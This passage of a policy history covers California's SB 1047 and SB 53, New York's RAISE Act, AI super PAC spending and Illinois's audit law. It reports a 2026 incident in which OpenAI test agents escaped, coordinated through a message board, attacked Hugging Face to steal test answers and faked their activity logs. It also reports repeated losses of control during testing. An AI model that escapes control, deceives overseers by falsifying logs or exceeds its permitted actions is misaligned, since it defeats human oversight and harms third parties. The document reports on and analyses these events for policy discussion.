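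Lofgren's point about liability was stronger, because a developer cannot watch or withdraw a model once others have downloaded it, and removing its safeguards may take very little work. The privacy committee's analysis noted that GPT-4 was reportedly trained on roughly 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, while OpenAI said that about 200,000 could begin to change a model's behavior. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety against all fine-tuning below the legal threshold.

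The sponsors answered that the amended bill no longer demanded a guarantee. A developer had to take reasonable care, and it was responsible only if its model had materially helped cause the harm. Calvin wrote that the developer would not be liable if an attacker could have done just as well without the model. The final wording may also have exempted some developers by accident, because under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a new covered model nor a "derivative" of the old one. But the bill would still have discouraged the open release of a model that could help destroy a power grid, and it is hard to see how a law against such harms could avoid this. How much would have been lost depended on whether open models of that size would be dangerous. Lofgren pointed to a federal report from the previous month that had found too little evidence to restrict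 them.

A related complaint was that the law should punish criminals rather than toolmakers. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. Anthropic gave the best reply in its July letter: no court would blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on one of its laptops, because the manufacturer could not have prevented the attack. But a company can train an AI model to refuse, so it has some power to stop the attack and should bear some responsibility for trying. This argument works well for closed models but is weaker for open ones, since users can train the refusals away.

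Critics also thought a model's size was a poor measure of its danger. The privacy committee partly agreed, noting that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, while one trained with 10^26 might turn out harmless. The sponsors relied on the yearly updates to correct such errors. But a model had to meet both the computing test and the cost test to be covered, and the agency could change only the first. If the price of computing halved, a model trained with 10^26 operations that had cost $100 million would cost $50 million and no longer be covered, even if the agency lowered the operation count. The cost test reassured start-ups, but the bill would have covered less of the danger each time computing became cheaper.

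OpenAI objected to state regulation itself. In its letter, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies with the right expertise should handle weapons and national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) added that a ban on releasing a dangerous open model in California would not stop someone in another state from posting it online. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision" of the bill, which he described as asking companies to do the safety testing they had already promised.

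The sponsors also answered that the bill did not apply where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it at any time. Its definition of a developer did not mention where a company was based, so a company that moved its headquarters but still sold to Californians would not obviously have escaped it. Even Anthropic, which preferred federal rules in principle, doubted that Congress would act in time. Still, if other states had followed with different rules, companies would have had to satisfy all of them, and SB 1047 could not have prevented that.

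### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols should be mandatory, and that a state law may be justified if Congress does nothing. But he objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in risky settings or for important decisions, and so applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model.

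In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener protested that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, since Newsom may have wanted a law based on risk, which would cover some small models and exempt harmless uses of large ones. But regulating a system by how it is deployed works better for a hiring tool or a medical device than for the harms SB 1047 targeted. A model that can explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous even in an ordinary chatbot, and its developer cannot know in advance which customer will ask.

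The argument about small models has some merit. A specialized protein-design system trained with far less than 10^26 operations might help someone make a weapon, and only the bill's whistleblower rules would have applied to it. But this is a reason to amend the bill or add a second law. The veto left no frontier model covered by the bill's duties, and Newsom offered no evidence that people would become careless about small models if the state regulated large ones. Broader coverage would also have regulated the smaller companies whose innovation he wanted to protect. He later signed SB 53, which also uses training compute to decide which models it covers, so he can hardly have considered a size threshold unacceptable in itself.

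Newsom's complaint that the bill lacked an empirical basis was more reasonable. Lofgren had also made it, noting that the bill required developers to consider federal guidance that did not yet exist. Nobody had a reliable test for whether a model could cause a critical harm, and two years later Anthropic was still struggling to determine this, as the previous section described. The sponsors could answer that "reasonable care" is a flexible standard that requires only what is possible at the time. But a company deciding whether to release a model would have had little idea what a court would later consider reasonable. Newsom asked Li and other experts to advise on a new approach, and their work led to the California report on frontier AI policy.

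Many of the bill's supporters did not believe that these arguments explained the veto. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Others pointed to Newsom's ambitions, since many people expected him to run for president in 2028 and a candidate would want Silicon Valley's money and goodwill. The circumstances fit this explanation. Newsom began his argument in the veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Wiener said that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms in time to amend the bill. Newsom also chose Li, who had publicly opposed the bill, to help find a replacement.

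None of this proves why Newsom vetoed the bill. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month, so he was not simply doing whatever the industry asked, although those bills dealt with narrower problems and threatened the largest developers less. The opposition of Pelosi and the other Democrats made the veto politically safer, whatever his reasons.

Anthropic was harsher about SB 1047 when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025 than it had been in its letter to the governor, writing of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the previous year's effort. That description fits the shutdown mechanism and the rules on test records, but the final bill left most of the safety protocol to the company. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, had summarized it as mostly a duty to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This summary leaves out the ban on releasing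 a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which would have let a court overrule a company's judgement that its model was safe.

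## California's SB 53, which made published safety frameworks binding

Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Since January 2026 the law has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine developers that don't follow their own frameworks. The companies still decide most of what their frameworks contain.

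### The report behind the bill

The experts Newsom had asked for advice published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They argued that developers know far more than anyone else about their models' abilities and dangers, and that policymakers need that knowledge to make good rules. As a warning, they cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. This reasoning also partly answered Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, since disclosure produces evidence even while experts disagree about the size of the risk.

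SB 53 began in January 2025 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May, and Wiener added the disclosure duties in July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a September hearing, traces much of the bill to the report. For example, developers must report serious incidents and the public may report them too, because this combination would probably gather the most evidence, according to the report. The state also receives summaries of the risks from models that a company uses only internally, since the report had warned that capable systems might learn to evade their overseers.

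SB 53 went against the report on one point by reserving its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models.

### How a company's own promises become law

A large developer must first write a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, according to the statute's text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer has to explain which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it applies. Other subjects include the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors and the dangers of models used only within the company.

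The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 does not require companies to adopt any particular standard, but if a company states in its framework that it follows a certain testing standard, that standard becomes binding on that company alone.

The company must then publish the framework on its website and comply with it. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, as long as it explains the redactions where it can and keeps the full text for five years. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results, how much outsiders were involved, and what else it did to follow the framework. Anyone can compare the report with the framework, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

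A large developer that fails to follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so a company that ignored its framework for six months could face one fine or many.

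Under SB 53, a company can change its framework at any time if it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days, but it breaks the law if it ignores a promise that is still in the published framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it treats as voluntary and keeps separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. The law would have allowed Anthropic to drop the promise even if it had been in the compliance framework.

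### Who has to do what

The law covers any developer that has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 sets no minimum training cost, so falling computing prices do not exempt models from it.

| | Frontier developer with lower revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish, follow and review every year |
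| Report on a new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Confidential summary to the state, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation | No retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

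A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
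- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The second item does not cover cyberattacks in which a human hacker closely directs a model, so a framework need not address them. The July 2025 draft had covered models that merely "assist in a cyberattack".

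A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The California report identified a gap in ordinary whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report illegal acts. An employee who revealed that a company had released a model in breach of its own safety policy might have had no protection, because the breach was legal. SB 53 makes such a breach illegal for large developers. It also gives special protections to employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers. If such an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear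 and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but the new provisions do not cover contractors, including outside testers.

Federal rules can substitute for the state's, but only on incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as SB 53. A developer that chooses to follow the designated federal rules no longer has to file a separate report under California's. If it then fails to meet the federal rules, it violates California law, so federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary could become enforceable by the state.

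### Why Newsom signed this bill

SB 53 left out the provisions of SB 1047 that developers feared most, including the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown mechanism and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the new law, a court can decide whether a company followed its framework, but not whether the framework was good enough.

The bill also became weaker during the summer. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described an amendment requiring yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. By the September hearing, further amendments had removed the audits to address opponents' concerns. The amendments also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500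 million and made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential. One change strengthened the bill by lowering the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50.

Anthropic supported the bill. It told the committee that the main requirements would formalize existing practices at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It argued that without a law, competition could give companies growing reason to cut back on safety and disclosure. This is the two-company problem from the first section, and SB 53 addresses part of it by requiring every large rival to disclose. It does little about a rival that discloses a weak framework and follows it.

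OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In a letter to Newsom, the company warned about what state rules would cost young companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears on the committee's lists of registered supporters and opponents.

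The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. They objected to fines of up to $1 million for what might be paperwork errors and wanted at least 60 days to correct a mistake before any penalty. They also quoted the California report's warning about size thresholds and complained that the bill did not cover dangerous models from small developers. But covering those developers would have created the burden on start-ups that OpenAI was warning about.

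The Assembly passed the final bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, a much wider margin than SB 1047's, and the Senate accepted the changes by 29 to 8 the next day, according to Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025).

In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (California Governor's office, 2025), Newsom said that the law balanced protecting communities with letting the industry grow, and his office pointed to the federal government's failure to act. The announcement carried a statement from the report's three leaders, including Fei-Fei Li, that the law moved California towards their principle of "trust but verify". Li had opposed SB 1047, so her approval gave Newsom a good answer to anyone who accused him of reversing himself. The bill also drew on advice he had commissioned, had the support of a leading developer, and demanded little of companies that were already publishing frameworks.

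Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI. ARI thinks the law lacks verification. The state has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Detailed frameworks and brief ones

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, described in the section on voluntary commitments, links specific dangers to tests, safeguards and a procedure for deciding whether to release a model. The Risk Management Framework that Elon Musk's xAI published in August 2025 was much shorter and relied heavily on a few pass marks. To be ready for release, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons. For loss of control, it had to lie less than half the time on MASK,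 a public benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. However, a model's tendency to lie on a benchmark is only loosely related to whether it would escape its developer's control.

xAI wrote that version before SB 53 became law, but a framework of the same kind could still comply. The statute requires a developer to describe its approach to each of the ten subjects, and a few sentences on each might be enough. It sets no minimum length, no required tests and no acceptable level of risk. The July draft had demanded a description "in specific detail", and those words are missing from the final text. A developer that skipped a subject altogether would violate the law, while one with a low pass mark would not.

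This gives companies a reason to promise less, because the attorney general can enforce every extra commitment. But brief promises can be easier to enforce. Anyone with access to the model can check whether it answers one in 20 restricted questions, whereas Anthropic's staff have struggled to decide whether a model gives "significant" help to a weapon-maker.

### The first accusation of a breach

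The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect, in a dispute over how to interpret OpenAI's safety framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under that framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards the framework required against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, as Nolan (2026) describes in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

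OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for such autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

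SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could owe a penalty even if it had honestly believed its own reading was right. But the attorney general would have to bring the case. His office declined to confirm or deny an investigation and has not since publicly announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

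### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test inside OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, about 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their activity logs.

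At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and none was reported. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Faking logs looks like this kind of deception, and the agents were taking a hacking test rather than one designed to provoke deception. The official's conclusion therefore seems to depend on whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which reasonable people could dispute.

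The July 2025 draft lacked that last condition. It also covered any loss of control that damaged property, even if nobody was hurt. That text would have made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that the attack was not reportable, so the amendments that eased the bill's passage probably made a practical difference within a year. Wiener says that SB 1047 would have covered the attack too.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders had little means of finding out, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027.

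Later that month OpenAI, which had fought the bill, asked California to strengthen it. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared makes systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from newer competitors, but he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. The new duties would pose little danger to start-ups if they applied only to companies above the existing $500 million threshold.

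### Investigations and lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

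On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targeted an issue facing "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

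The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 was meant to punish. But the laws cited on its first page are California's much older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. These give the state an advantage because they let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 provides only a fine for violating a framework. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that other statutes make unlawful, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the state's case.

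Four advocacy groups had used the same law a few days earlier. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they asked a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies over incidents in which models acted without human control. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and by early December 2026 he had not announced any.

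## New York's RAISE Act and the election fight over its sponsor

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, at first resembled the bill Newsom had vetoed in California, but was revised until it was close to SB 53. Alex Bores, a Democrat and former engineer at the software company Palantir, sponsored it in the state Assembly. When he ran for Congress in 2026, investors and executives from the AI industry paid for a campaign against him. A rival network with money from Anthropic spent even more to support him.

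### How the text changed

The state Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of a frontier model, a technique called knowledge distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

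Developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, keep records of their tests and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which BillTrack50 summarizes as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Bores's original bill had also required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

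The release ban drew the same complaint as the one in SB 1047. The Reason Foundation objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, wrote that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

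Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders promised to pass a second bill rewriting it, known in New York as a chapter amendment. The text she signed was still the June version, with its release ban and cost thresholds, though both sides had agreed that it would never take effect in that form. She signed the chapter amendment, which repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, on 27 March 2026.

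| | June 2025 bill | December 2025 agreement | March 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, plus some distilled models | Revenue line of $500 million to replace the cost thresholds | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties for developers above $500 million in revenue |
| Outside audits | None | None | None |
| Ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | Yes | Still in the signed text, awaiting the rewrite | No |
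| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | Lower maximums promised | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Closeness to California's law | Closer to the vetoed SB 1047 | Rewrite to follow SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with some stricter terms |

The most important change was the removal of the release ban. The June text would have let a court find that a company was wrong to release a model, but under the final text, as in California, a court can decide only whether the company followed its own framework and told the truth about it. The final text also dropped the distillation rule, so the law won't cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if a company has copied much of a frontier model's ability into it.

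A few changes made the law stricter. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject. California's legislators had deleted similar words from SB 53, so a New York prosecutor would have a better argument against a developer whose framework gives each subject only a sentence or two.

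### What takes effect on 1 January 2027

From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe one has. But New York copied California's definition of an incident almost word for word. If New York's officials interpret it as California's did, developers would still not have to report an event like the attack on Hugging Face.

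Large frontier developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement that lists their names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. They must renew it every two years or when something material changes, and they may not build, release or run a frontier model in New York without a current one. The penalty for missing or false statements is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue even for the smallest company that has to register. The attorney general might also be able to seek the larger penalties, since they apply to failures to file required documents.

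A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, will receive the reports and run the register. The registered developers will share its costs, so it doesn't depend on the legislature for money. It can write rules to carry out the law and may consider further reporting duties, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks or publish more information after an incident. SB 53 created no office with comparable power. Starting in 2028, the New York office must also publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

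This lets New York tighten disclosure without passing another law, which would help if today's reports turn out to be vague. But the office has no stated power to stop a release or set an acceptable level of risk, and only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework. The act also has no whistleblower protections of its own, although California's experience suggests that an enforcer may need insiders to tell it about a breach.

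### Who paid for the campaigns

Both sides spent through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

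Public First Action is a nonprofit that supports stronger safeguards and opposes federal efforts to block state laws without an adequate replacement. Its leader is Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. The group has ties to three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Anthropic gave the nonprofit a total of $40 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of the super PACs.

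Anthropic barred the use of its gifts on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). That condition limits the direct use of the money, but a gift that pays for public education can free other donations for campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to the super PAC supporting Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot see who originally gave that money. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

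Leading the Future supported the final RAISE Act but still tried to defeat its sponsor, Bores. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) attributes this largely to his push for a stricter version than the one Hochul accepted. The two networks also disagreed less about preemption than their advertising suggested. Carson told CNBC that federal law could naturally override state laws if Congress adopted a comprehensive approach.

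### The primary in Manhattan

Bores was running to succeed Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th congressional district, and Leading the Future made him its first target in late 2025. By March 2026 its network had spent $1.95 million against him, while pro-safety groups had spent about $600,000 supporting him. Public First's poll showed him leading with 20% of the vote, while Leading the Future's poll showed him well behind the leader at 11%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Prediction markets favoured another candidate, Micah Lasher, by a wide margin.

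On 23 June Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had by then spent about $8 million against Bores, and pro-safety groups had spent $19 million for him. Public First spent about $15 million of the $19 million. No AI company spent heavily on Lasher, but Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City, spent $10 million supporting him.

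Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted and Public First had supported more heavily than any other candidate, lost. But his defeat did not give Leading the Future a friendlier member of Congress, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", he told the AI companies on election night.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* also quotes Calvin as saying that the network's failure to celebrate showed it knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. Calvin's account leaves out the $19 million spent on Bores's behalf, which could explain much of his rise, though the backlash may also have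 been real.

Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought neither side got what it wanted. He told Rogelberg that Public First had hoped to show it could elect "a vocal AI regulation champion". His view fits the result best. Lasher was already the favourite in March, before most of the money arrived, so there is little reason to think either network decided the race.

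### The November results

AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million on the midterms by 6 November, according to Gage. Of that, groups favouring light regulation, mainly the Leading the Future network, spent $27.9 million. Groups favouring stronger rules, including Public First and several smaller organizations, spent $44.4 million. Another tracker, cited by Stan, put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Both figures predate the committees' post-election filings, which were due on 3 December.

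Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. It lost all three races that Gage counts as competitive. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham. Estimates of what the network spent on Graham range from $3.2 million in federal records to $4.8 million in press reports. The other two were House races in Montana and North Carolina. The network had more than $20 million left after the election.

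The Democrats backed by Public First won. They included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will represent California's 11th district in Congress, as well as Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, two in Texas and one each in Alabama and Florida, but Senator Pete Ricketts won in Nebraska. Leading the Future had backed the winner of the Florida race, Democrat Jared Moskowitz.

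Each network described the outcome to its own advantage. Public First called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might." Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

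The results support Altman's remark more than Carson's. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night. Leading the Future's three losing candidates were all Republicans, and a candidate's party alone correctly predicts eight of the nine Public First results above. If Public First's money had been decisive, its Republicans should have done better.

The same caution applies to two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which attacked candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets, but both groups counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the list contains ten people. Nine were Republicans, and the other was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. A national swing towards Democrats can't explain Gomez's defeat, but one race is weak evidence that the groups' spending caused it.

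### Why win rates mislead

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had primaries still to come, according to CNBC. A network can build a record like this by backing candidates who would have won anyway. If it backed 26 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning, about 25 would be expected to win even if its money had no effect.

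In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found this pattern in the cryptocurrency industry's campaign, which Leading the Future used as a model for its own. The crypto network Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Competitive races are more informative but still hard to interpret. Groups often spend more when their candidate is in trouble, so heavy spending can accompany defeat without causing it. In Manhattan, the two sides' spending may also have partly cancelled out. Measuring the effect of the $8 million spent against Bores would require knowing how he would have done without it and without the money supporters gave in response, which nobody can observe.

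The winners do not necessarily have a mandate on AI either, because voters may have been persuaded by ads about other issues. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 video advertising campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat because he had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

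AI did matter to voters in other ways. They sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in an NBC exit poll 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But being angry about a data centre's use of water or electricity is different from supporting published safety frameworks. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and measures.

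### The effect on other legislators

Campaign money can influence laws even if it rarely changes who wins. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes White as saying before the primary that the super PACs were largely "sending a message to other candidates" about AI regulation. One new member of Congress has little power over national law, but hundreds of other politicians could see what had happened to Bores.

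Suppose a legislator thinks that sponsoring a strict bill carries a one-in-five chance of attracting an $8 million attack, and that the attack would cut the chance of re-election by ten percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers that chance by two points on average. A legislator with a narrow majority might leave the bill to someone else, and the network would not have to spend anything. A rival network can reduce this risk by promising to defend its allies. Carson described that as Public First's aim, and told politicians they need not fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep", as quoted in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*.

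The crypto industry seemed to prove in 2024 that the threat worked. Its super PACs helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a leading critic, and Congress then passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to currencies such as the dollar. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the industry spent $64 million in 2026 to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won anyway. White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to fear such spending, and Hashim expects the same for AI.

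Several politicians had ignored the threat even before November. New York's legislature passed more AI bills in June 2026, including one by Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes on disclosing training data, according to City & State (2026). In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. These cases probably make the threat look weaker than it was, because a legislator who quietly decided not to sponsor a bill would leave no vote or public statement to count.

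## Illinois's requirement of independent audits

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. No other American state requires this, and legislators in California and New York had dropped audit clauses from their bills before the final votes.

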